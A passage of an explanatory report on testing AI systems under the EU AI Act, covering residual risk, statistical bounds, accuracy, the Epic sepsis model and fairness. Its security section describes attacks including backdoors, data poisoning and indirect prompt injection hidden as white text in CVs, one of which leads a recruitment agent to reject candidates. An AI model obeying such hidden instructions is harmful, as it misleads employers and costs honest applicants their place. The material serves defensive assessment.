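The provider therefore has to reduce each risk as far as technically feasible and also judge the remaining risk acceptable. It is less clear whether the provider may consider cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe what happened when the Commission insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risks as far as possible without considering cost. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

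The two scholars preferred a criterion from safety engineering, *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), under which a company may skip only measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose the check for short CVs is in place, and one lost interview a year remains. A person could read all 400 scans in about 33 hours a year, at five minutes each. Under ALARP, the firm would struggle to call 33 hours grossly disproportionate to a lost interview, but it could refuse a measure that took 3,000 hours. Under a literal reading of "as far as possible", it would have to take both measures. The phrase "technically feasible" could also support the literal reading, although Article 9 limits the duty to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce.

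Acceptability also depends on who bears the risk. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on autonomous robots, argues that a residual risk is acceptable only if it is limited, somebody can justify it publicly, and the judgement remains open to revision. Whether a risk is limited depends, in this account, on how many people it affects and whether the harm is reversible, as well as on its probability and severity. Justifying it requires asking who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get redress. The risk from the dropped pages is hard to justify on these terms. The employer gains from faster screening, while the applicants who send scans bear the risk, never agreed to it and may never learn why they were rejected.

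A technical standard could in principle supply the missing figure, but CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) does not. Two European standards bodies wrote this draft, also called prEN 18228, to support the Act. It requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", both for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex offers only guidance on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The text may still change after public comment, which closed in Germany on 11 November 2026 according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page of the German standards institute.

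Such "objective" criteria still depend on judgment. A test can show objectively that a file reader drops a page in fewer than 1% of scans, but someone has to decide whether 1% is acceptable.

### May a company make this judgement?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino take seriously the objection that companies have a commercial interest in choosing the less costly option when in doubt. They cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. They concede that Google may have been too cautious before, but argue that fear of a competitor is not a principled reason for the public to bear more risk.

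It also matters who decides what risk is acceptable for society, a judgement the Commission has called "an eminently political responsibility". *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman, in an inquiry into AI standards, noted that these bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. prEN 18228 sets no levels of acceptable risk, so the hardest of these choices falls to the company instead of the standards bodies.

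Companies may not be ready to assess risks to fundamental rights. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers and deployers of AI in areas such as employment, education and policing. None of them assessed these risks in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical problems, or legal and business risks, and some also checked for bias. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the AI Act's duties applied, so practice may have improved since.

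The main argument for letting the company judge is that somebody has to do so before release, and the company knows its system best. A single figure set by an authority could hardly suit hiring, school exams and border control alike. Legislators have already made some of the largest value judgements by deciding which uses to ban and which to treat as high-risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that a strict rule leaves the value judgement in place and encourages companies to hide it, as the medical device consultants advised.

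The two scholars conclude that companies can make the judgement if regulators guide them and affected people have a say. This seems right, since the objections are mostly to a company deciding alone and in private. Under Recital 65, which Punzi and colleagues quote, the provider should likewise document and explain its choices and involve outsiders "when relevant". The software firm could, for example, show its proposed error threshold to a trade union and a disability organisation before testing, and record why it accepted or rejected their objections. But a recital creates no duty by itself, and the firm could easily avoid involving outsiders by claiming that it isn't relevant to do so.

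### What a clean test shows

Once the provider has chosen a threshold, it has to show that the system meets it. Suppose the firm runs the whole tool on 300 test applications and finds no serious error. Gasiola and colleagues warn that recording the error rate as zero in such cases gives companies a reason to collect little data, because smaller tests are likely to find fewer errors. They mention the upper confidence bound as a more cautious choice.

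The calculation behind the earlier example of 300 clean scans works for any number of tests. If each test has an error probability of p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, and ln(0.05) ≈ −3, so np ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/n.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors among 10,000 applicants at that rate |
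|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

So after 300 tests with no serious errors, the system could still make 100 such errors a year among the employer's 10,000 applicants. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

Rare harms need far more tests. One death in 20 years is one in 200,000 applications, and the firm would need about 600,000 tests without a failure to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. In practice it has to rely on another safeguard, such as a rule that the employer checks every welder's certificate before work starts.

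The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 applications come from 30 scanners, ten from each, and the file reader either handles all ten from a scanner or fails on all ten, the firm has only 30 independent tests and the bound is about 10%. If results from the same scanner are similar but not identical, a common approximation for the effective number of tests is n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the size of each batch and r is the correlation within it. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 300 tests are equivalent to about 55 independent tests, which gives a bound of roughly 5.5%.

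The tests also have to come from the same conditions as real use. Suppose the file reader never fails on flat office scans but drops a page in 20% of phone photos. A test on 300 office scans would find no failures, but if 100 of the employer's 400 scans were phone photos, 20 applicants a year would lose a page. A similar problem arises with small groups. If only 30 of the 300 test applications came from disabled people, the upper bound on their failure rate would be about 10%, even if the whole test found no failures.

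The bound holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, it doubles to 6/n, or 2% after 300 tests. The firm also has to count every test. If its tool fails 1% of the time, a batch of 300 tests has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the firm ran 20 such batches and reported only the best, it would have a failure-free batch to report about 63% of the time. After repairing a fault, the firm needs fresh applications for the next test, because the repair may work only on the cases that revealed the fault.

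The rule does not cover attackers, because they adapt. For example, 300 tests on ordinary CVs without a failure do not show how long an applicant would need to find a hidden instruction that works.

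## How are vulnerabilities to attack found and measured?

Attackers pick the inputs most likely to make a system fail, and when one doesn't work they try another. Assessors have to search for vulnerabilities in the same way, and then measure how often the attacks they find succeed. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim in a test.

### Faults and attacks

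Article 15 of the AI Act separates robustness, which concerns errors and faults, from cybersecurity, which concerns attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), machine-learning research on robustness, by contrast, covers unwanted changes in a model's output whether or not an attacker caused them.

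The same weakness can be both a lack of robustness and a vulnerability. The ranking tool drops the second page of some scans by accident, which is a lack of robustness. But a welder whose expired certificate is on page two could find out which scans lose a page and send one on purpose, which would make the fault a vulnerability too.

### The classes of attack

Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists the attacks that providers of high-risk systems must address where appropriate. A May 2026 draft European standard, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*), defines these attacks in more detail.

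In *data poisoning*, the attacker manipulates the data a model learns from or looks up during use. For example, an employee with access to the hiring records could mark every past applicant from one training college as a success, and the tool would learn to favour that college. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from another European standards body, warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where they got any public training data and how they used it.

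*Model poisoning* is tampering with the model or with a pre-trained component. The attacker may add a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests will miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change that makes the system behave very differently. CEN-CENELEC gives the example of a noise pattern that misleads an image recognition system. In a CV, the change might be a few altered words that mean the same to a recruiter but move the applicant up a hundred places in the ranking. Such attacks are also called *evasion*.

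*Confidentiality attacks* extract or infer information that should stay secret. An attacker might work out whether a particular person appears in the hiring records, or copy the model by submitting thousands of CVs and recording the ranks. A stolen copy also helps with other attacks, because the attacker can practise them on it unobserved.

Article 15 also mentions *model flaws*, which are weaknesses in a model's design or configuration that exist whether or not anyone exploits them.

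The hidden text in the CV is an *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker places instructions in material that a language model will read later. In a direct injection, the attacker gives the instructions to the system openly, as a user. The attack works because the model receives the firm's instructions and the applicant's text together and cannot reliably tell which to follow. In *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026) consider indirect injection especially dangerous because the system silently takes in the harmful text from documents or web pages.

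Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, but its phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" is broad enough to include it. The draft standard defines prompt injection separately from adversarial examples, which makes sense because adversarial examples are small changes to an input, while a prompt injection can be an entire paragraph hidden in a CV.

### Who could attack, and where

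Before testing anything, the firm needs to work out what it is protecting and from whom, which security engineers call *threat modelling*. This seems to be rare in transport research. Conti and colleagues reviewed 35 transport studies that used language models and related AI, and found that only one included even a partial vulnerability assessment. Those were research projects, so companies with products to sell may do better.

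The firm starts with a list of its assets. ETSI requires an inventory that also shows how the assets depend on one another. For the ranking tool, the inventory would include the hiring records, the language model, the firm's standing instructions to the model, the file reader, the ranking formula and the applicants' personal data.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy, sorts attacks partly by whether the attacker wants to damage a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. Consider a tool that ranks applicants. An applicant who wants a better rank attacks the tool's integrity. A competitor who wants to copy the model is after confidential information. Someone who uploads files that crash the file reader on the day of a deadline attacks the tool's availability.

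The firm then goes through the places where each attacker could get in and chooses a test for each:

| Entry point | Possible attacker | Attack | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded CVs | Applicant | Hidden instructions or small misleading changes | Compare the rank of the same CV with and without the change |
| Hiring records | Employee | Data poisoning | Alter some records in a copy of the data, retrain the tool and see how far the ranks move |
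| Licensed language model | Someone who had access to it earlier | Model poisoning | Check that the file is the one the developer released, and repeat the developer's evaluations |
| Trial accounts | Competitor | Copying the model | Build a copy from the tool's answers and see how closely it matches |

ETSI requires companies to repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use. It also requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for each component they hand over. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the file after the developer released it, but the file may have contained a backdoor before then.

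The firm can use this exercise to remove some entry points before any test. For example, if the language model can interpret photographs but the tool never uses that ability, the firm can switch it off. ETSI treats such unused functions as a risk that developers have to manage.

### Measuring success

Suppose the testers take 200 CVs that the tool ranks outside the top 50, hide an instruction in each and submit them again, one at a time. If 30 now reach the top 50, the attack success rate is 30/200 = 15%.

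Some of those CVs may have moved only because any extra text can shift a rank. The testers can check this by hiding harmless text of the same length in the same 200 CVs. If four of these CVs (2%) reach the top fifty, the instruction accounts for roughly 13 of the 15 percentage points.

The rate also depends on what counts as success. If the testers counted any rise in rank, they might find 120 successes and report 60% for the same attack on the same tool. Reaching the top fifty is the better criterion here, because the recruiters seldom read further. If a report gives only the percentage, readers can't tell which criterion the testers used.

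A computer can check whether a CV is in the top fifty, but deciding whether an answer reveals personal data from the hiring records is harder. Testers often use a second language model to judge this because they have too many answers to read. Small errors by this judge matter a lot when few attacks succeed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge correctly identifies all ten but also counts 2% of the 990 failures as successes. The total would be about 30, three times the true number. If the judge instead missed half the real successes but made no other errors, the total would be five. Testers should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including attacks it rated as failures.

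The report should also state what the testers knew. In a *white-box* test, they know everything about the system, including the model's internal numbers. In a *black-box* test, they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. An ordinary applicant knows less than most black-box testers because she never sees her rank, whereas a competitor with a trial account sees it immediately. If the firm built its tool on a language model that anyone can download, both can study that part of the system on their own computers. A low success rate is therefore fairly strong evidence of security if the testers knew everything about the tool, but weak evidence if they knew nothing.

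Risk depends on how many people try an attack as well as on its success rate. If 100 of the employer's 10,000 applicants hide an instruction and 15% of them succeed, 15 honest applicants lose their place in the top fifty. If others learn that the trick works and 1,000 applicants try it, 150 will succeed and compete for fifty places, and the ranking will be useless.

### One attempt or a hundred

A low success rate per attempt may offer little protection against an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

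| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

The same figures apply to 100 applicants who try once each. Each applicant has a 1% chance of getting through, but the employer faces a 63% chance that at least one will.

Attempts are often not independent. Suppose 1% of possible hidden instructions always work on the tool and the other 99% never do. An attacker who picks one instruction at random and submits it 100 times has a 1% chance of succeeding, while one who submits 100 different instructions picked at random has a 63% chance. The average success rate per attempt is 1% in both cases. Testers should therefore report how many different attacks they tried and how often they repeated each, as well as the total number of attempts.

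A success threshold per attacker is better than one per attempt. If a firm wants an attacker with 100 attempts to succeed at most 5% of the time, each attempt must have no more than about a 0.05% chance of success, because 1 − 0.9995^100 is roughly 5%. By the 3/n rule, the firm would need about 6,000 independent attempts without a success to show this.

Reducing the number of attempts may be easier. ETSI suggests limiting how often outsiders can query a model. If the employer accepts only five applications per person and the chance per attempt stays at 1%, an applicant who uses all five succeeds about 5% of the time. The limit fails if she can practise on a trial account or a copy of the model and then submit only the version that works.

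### Fixing, retesting and attackers who adapt

Suppose the firm installs a filter that removes white text, repeats the test with 200 new CVs, and none of them reaches the top fifty. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack's success rate, but only for applicants who keep using white text.

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may still fail against others, because the testers wrote the attacks before they knew the defence, and the developer may have adjusted it until it stopped those particular attacks. An attacker studies the defence first and then looks for a way round it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored their attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of those defences.

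A fixed set of attacks is still useful for comparing versions of a tool and noticing when an update brings back an old vulnerability. To learn about attackers who adapt, the firm needs *red teaming*, in which testers play the attacker and invent new attacks as they go. The testers should know how the defence works, since real attackers may find out. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills. This seems sensible because the people who built a filter have probably already blocked every attack they could think of.

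Suppose the red team finds another way to hide text, and it works on 24 of 200 CVs, or 12%. If the firm then removes all invisible text, the new filter would also delete words the tool needs, because many scanned CVs contain an invisible layer of machine-readable text that makes them searchable. The retest therefore has to include ordinary CVs.

A better fix is to give the tool only an image of each page, so that it works from roughly what a recruiter would see. A visible instruction might still raise a CV's rank, but a recruiter who opened the CV would probably notice it.

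No single measure is likely to be enough, and Article 15 calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Reading only the page image is a preventive measure. The firm could detect attacks by comparing the text in the file with the text on the page, and respond by sending suspicious CVs to a person. It could resolve a successful attack by ranking the applicants for that vacancy again. It could control the damage by, for instance, having recruiters also read a random sample of CVs from further down the list.

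Limiting damage matters more if the tool can act by itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that also schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. An instruction hidden in a CV might make such an agent reject other candidates. Nannini and colleagues argue for restricting an agent's permissions outside the language model, so that the limits hold even if an attacker has manipulated the model. For example, if the email system sends rejections only after a recruiter approves them, an instruction in a CV cannot bypass that check.

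The 3/n rule does not apply when the red team stops finding attacks that work, so the firm should instead record the version tested, what the testers knew, how many people worked for how long, which attacks they tried and which still work. A reader learns far more from "Three testers with full access found nothing in two weeks" than from "the tool passed red teaming".

ETSI requires the developer to tell the organisation that runs the system about any threat the developer cannot resolve, and that organisation must inform its users. The organisation must also run its own tests on the system before deployment, with the developer's support. The employer might discover, for example, that its application website converts every CV to plain text, which makes hidden text look the same as the rest, so the firm's check misses it.

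### What the law and the standards specify

The AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires cybersecurity measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the provider has to choose a threshold and justify it, as it does for other risks under Article 9.

prEN 18282 is meant to turn this part of Article 15 into a procedure. The provider determines the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft has separate clauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality and red teaming, and others on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and on acceptance criteria. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI, so a stolen password or an unprotected server falls under conventional security standards.

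CEN-CENELEC state that the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure, provided it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility is reasonable while defences against prompt injection remain unreliable, but it also lets a provider call an expensive test unattainable.

The standard may also lag behind the attacks. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that recent research on attacks against agents had come too late for the working drafts. The draft went out for comment in May. The German comment period closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC plan to publish the final version in January 2027.

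ETSI's standard is already available and covers AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. It states what developers and operators must do but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. NIST's taxonomy is voluntary and supplies a common vocabulary. For generative AI, it includes prompt injection, attacks through suppliers and the security of agents. The OECD notes that the taxonomy pairs each kind of attack with countermeasures and their limitations, which makes it a good starting point for choosing tests. The taxonomy also covers misuse by a system's own users, which is relevant to testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities.

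A provider may be able to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for "products with digital elements", a category that includes much commercial software. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system within its scope counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the manufacturer's processes must meet its requirements for handling vulnerabilities, and the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

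Because of the last condition, the firm could not rely on this rule if it secured its servers and logins but neglected the risk from hidden instructions. Recital 77 of the AI Act explains that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should cover data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. The firm therefore avoids some duplicate paperwork but still has to run most of the tests.

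The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness. The firm could use it for the white-text attack but would still have to deal with accidentally dropped pages under the AI Act itself. The 2026 amendment copied the rule into a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible, and according to the amendment's recitals, the relationship between the two laws should stay the same. Article 12 applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for recruitment tools do.

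## How is safety tested before people rely on a system?

As Khlaaf argued, a system can do what its maker intended and still be unsafe. For example, a tool that favours applicants who resemble successful past hires may highly rank an experienced welder whose certificate has expired, even if it reads his whole CV. Testers therefore need a list of hazards before they choose their tests.

### Two ways of finding hazards

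*Failure mode and effects analysis* goes through a system part by part. Engineers write down how each part could fail, why, what would follow and how anyone would notice. One line for the ranking tool might read:

| Part | Failure | Cause | Effect | How anyone would notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Drops page two | Some scanners save each page as a separate image, and the reader opens only the first | The tool ranks the applicant on half a CV | A recruiter opens the original file | Compare the pages in the file with the pages read, and stop if the numbers differ |

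This remedy is better than the check for short CVs because it also catches long CVs that lose a page and does not flag a sixteen-year-old's CV for being short.

Khlaaf considers the method a poor fit for AI. It comes from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and at known rates. Software failures are systematic: they have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design. The file reader's 25% failure rate therefore depends on which scanners the applicants use, and at another employer it could be zero or 100%. This objection weakens the failure rates more than the list of failures, which is still useful. Khlaaf's more serious objection is that analyzing parts separately misses harm that arises from the way they work together.

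*System-theoretic process analysis*, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the losses that people want to avoid. It treats the system and its users as controllers that take actions and receive feedback. The analysts ask of each action whether it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. One line might read:

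| Loss | Action | When it is unsafe | How it could happen | Rule to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An injury at work | The recruiter sends a job offer | Nobody has checked the welder's certificate | The recruiter thinks a high rank means the tool checked it, while the firm expects the recruiter to do so | The hiring software blocks the offer until someone enters the certificate's expiry date |

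No part has failed here, so the first method would probably miss the hazard. Both analyses depend on what the analysts can imagine, but each line suggests a test. The firm can run files from twenty kinds of scanner through the reader, and it can give recruiters a strong applicant with an expired certificate to see whether anyone notices.

### What "accurate enough" leaves open

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, show that applying this phrase involves many value judgements. They begin with an app said to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 20 of 10,000 moles are melanomas, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate, even though it misses all 20.

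The developer first has to choose a metric. *Recall* is the share of melanomas that the system finds, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines the two into one number, but a system with 90% precision and 30% recall gets the same score, 45%, as one with 30% precision and 90% recall. The first misses most melanomas, and the second raises many false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see advantages in reporting the metrics separately. A developer could instead count a missed melanoma as, say, fifty false alarms, but would then have to justify that weighting.

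The test data have to resemble the cases the system will be used on. If the developer has several photos of each patient, all the photos of any one patient should go into either the training data or the test data, because the system will be used on new patients. Representing every kind of patient is hard. Two sexes, five age bands, six skin types and two diagnoses make 120 combinations, so a test with 1,200 images has only ten for each on average.

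Suppose a developer requires at least 85% recall for release, and the system finds 90 of 100 melanomas. Its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%. The system passes if the developer considers only the measured recall, but fails if the whole interval must lie above the minimum.

Developers often set the minimum performance by comparing the system with people, but they have to decide which people. Dermatologists, for example, differ in skill, so the system could be required to match the average one or the best. The minimum also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, while a lower level may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

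The Act requires the provider to document its metrics and justify them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think uniform thresholds cannot work across such different uses, and they are probably right. But this also means that two providers of similar tools can publish accuracy figures that nobody can compare.

### Calibration, unusual inputs and fallback

A system that reports how sure it is should be *calibrated*. When it gives predictions a 90% probability, about 90% of them should be correct. Suppose the file reader estimates the probability that it has read every page of a scan. It reports 95% for 800 scans, of which 93% were read in full, and 70% for another 200, of which only 50% were read in full. The *calibration error*, the average gap weighted by the number of scans, is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 percentage points. The gap is much larger, at 20 points, for the doubtful scans, where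 the firm most needs a reliable figure.

Testers also need inputs that are rare in ordinary data. Buscemi and colleagues list stress tests, which use extreme loads or unusual cases, and *chaos engineering*, in which testers deliberately break something under realistic conditions. The firm could submit forty-page CVs, upside-down scans and empty files, then cut the connection to the language model halfway through a batch. The tool should report the problem rather than rank the remaining applicants on whatever text it already had.

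A *fallback* is what the system does when it cannot work reliably, such as handing the case to a person. The firm might send every scan with a reported probability below 80% to a recruiter. It then has to test whether the recruiters can handle the volume, because the fallback gives no protection if nobody has time to carry it out. Recruiters can easily review ten scans a week, but if the model stops working on the day of a deadline, 2,000 CVs may arrive at once.

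### Do people catch the errors?

Buscemi and colleagues' scheme includes checks that a person can supervise the system and take control at any time. A recruiter may be able to do both and still never notice an error. Testers can check for this by planting known errors in ordinary work and counting how many the recruiters catch. The estimate of five lost interviews a year assumed that recruiters correct half of the wrong rankings. If they catch only 10 of 50 planted errors, the estimate rises to eight.

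The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, since people who see an error in every third case will check more carefully than usual. It also helps to have a second group do the same work without the tool. If that group finds more of the unqualified welders, the tool has made the recruiters less careful.

### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019.

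According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary of the 2021 study, Epic had reported an *AUROC* of 0.76 to 0.83, while the researchers found 0.63. This metric is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases, or 67%, as NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, also reports. The full results were:

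| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model classified about 80% of stays correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly. Doctors also learned little from the alerts, since only 183 of the patients whom the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

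The two sets of figures differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is of little use to them. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

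Later studies confirmed the weak result. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model and found an AUROC of 0.65. Scores at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

Epic released a much better second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, and it outperformed the original at every site. False alarms remained common: with the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, hospitals in 95 organisations used the new version,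 but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The new version's results also depend on how researchers define sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The calibration error was 5 to 7 percentage points, which is large when at most 2.9% of patients had sepsis.

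Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They first used each patient's highest score, counting only the last eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and got an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead checked throughout the stay whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62. The first method produced 6 false alerts for every correct one, while the second produced 24, which is closer to what a nurse experiences.

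Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for too many alerts. The AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that mattered. They tested a version of the model without local training, so a hospital that adapts the model may do better, but it should still test its muting rule together with the model.

### Testing where the system will be used

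Wong and colleagues found that the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, a health system in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alerts with Michigan's. Local routines also matter, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. For this reason, they had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory. Neither hospital could have got these figures from tests at the developer's own sites.

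The safest local test is a *silent trial*, in which the system runs on real cases without anyone seeing its output. Dutta and colleagues ran one for more than five months before their hospitals considered using the model. Wong and colleagues tested a model already in use, and they warn that this may have inflated its measured accuracy, because an alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. A silent trial avoids this problem but cannot show how staff respond to alerts, so a small live trial should follow. For the ranking tool, the employer could first let recruiters read every CV as usual while the tool ranks them in the background.

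Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release, alone or with a future deployer. The rule originally covered uses such as recruitment, and a 2026 amendment extended it to AI in products such as medical devices. For some other products, including cars, aircraft and machinery, each member state can decide whether to allow such trials, but must adopt its own rules before allowing them.

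The provider needs a testing plan that the market surveillance authority has approved, and participants normally have to give informed consent. A trial may last six months and can be extended once by the same length. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. In hiring, a rejection is difficult to reverse once someone else has the job, so the employer should have a person review every rejection before sending it.

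### Harmful output from chatbots and image generators

A chatbot's answer often cannot be marked right or wrong, so testers start from a list of outputs it should never produce, such as dangerous medical advice or encouragement of self-harm. They write requests like those of ordinary users and submit each several times, because the answers vary. People or a second model then judge the answers by written rules. Testers should report a separate failure rate for each kind of harm, because an overall rate can hide a serious problem. If 100 of 10,000 test requests concern self-harm and the chatbot handles half of those badly but all the others well, the overall failure rate is only 0.5%. Testers should also count how many harmless requests the chatbot refuses, since one that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

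EU law now makes such testing necessary in practice for one kind of output. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers any other system for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, if the provider has not added reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to produce such material.

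The ban applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it covers image generators that Articles 9 to 15 do not. It does not explicitly require testing, but according to the recitals of the European Union's amendment, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. A provider can hardly demonstrate this without measuring how likely its system is to produce that output.

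The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, and detecting abuse. The provider could try a set of forbidden requests first with these safeguards off, to learn what the model can do, and then with them on. The tests should include foreseeable ways around the safeguards, such as rewording a refused request, as well as deliberate attacks. They should also include lawful requests, such as trying on clothes virtually or making medical illustrations, to see whether the filters block too much.

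Testers can use pictures of adults who have explicitly consented. Tests for child sexual abuse material are legally riskier. The recitals allow red teaming to check compliance with the ban, but the exemption depends on a defence under national law. A provider can avoid some of this risk by testing only its request filter, without generating images.

The law sets no acceptable failure rate. If 3,000 varied requests produce no forbidden image, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. At 5,000 such requests a day, the system could still produce up to five forbidden images daily. It is also unclear how often an outcome must recur to count as "reproducible", which matters because users, like attackers, can keep trying.

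The provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report, which is easier on its own website than with a model that people download. Downloadable models need a separate test, because a filter on the provider's website doesn't apply when someone runs the model on their own computer.

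## How is fairness measured, and why do the measures conflict?

Assessors usually measure fairness by comparing a system's decisions across groups. They can compare how often the decisions are favourable, how often they are wrong, or how often the favourable ones turn out to be right. If the predicted property is more common in one group than in another, a system that treats the groups equally on one measure will nearly always treat them unequally on another.

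### Three measures and an example

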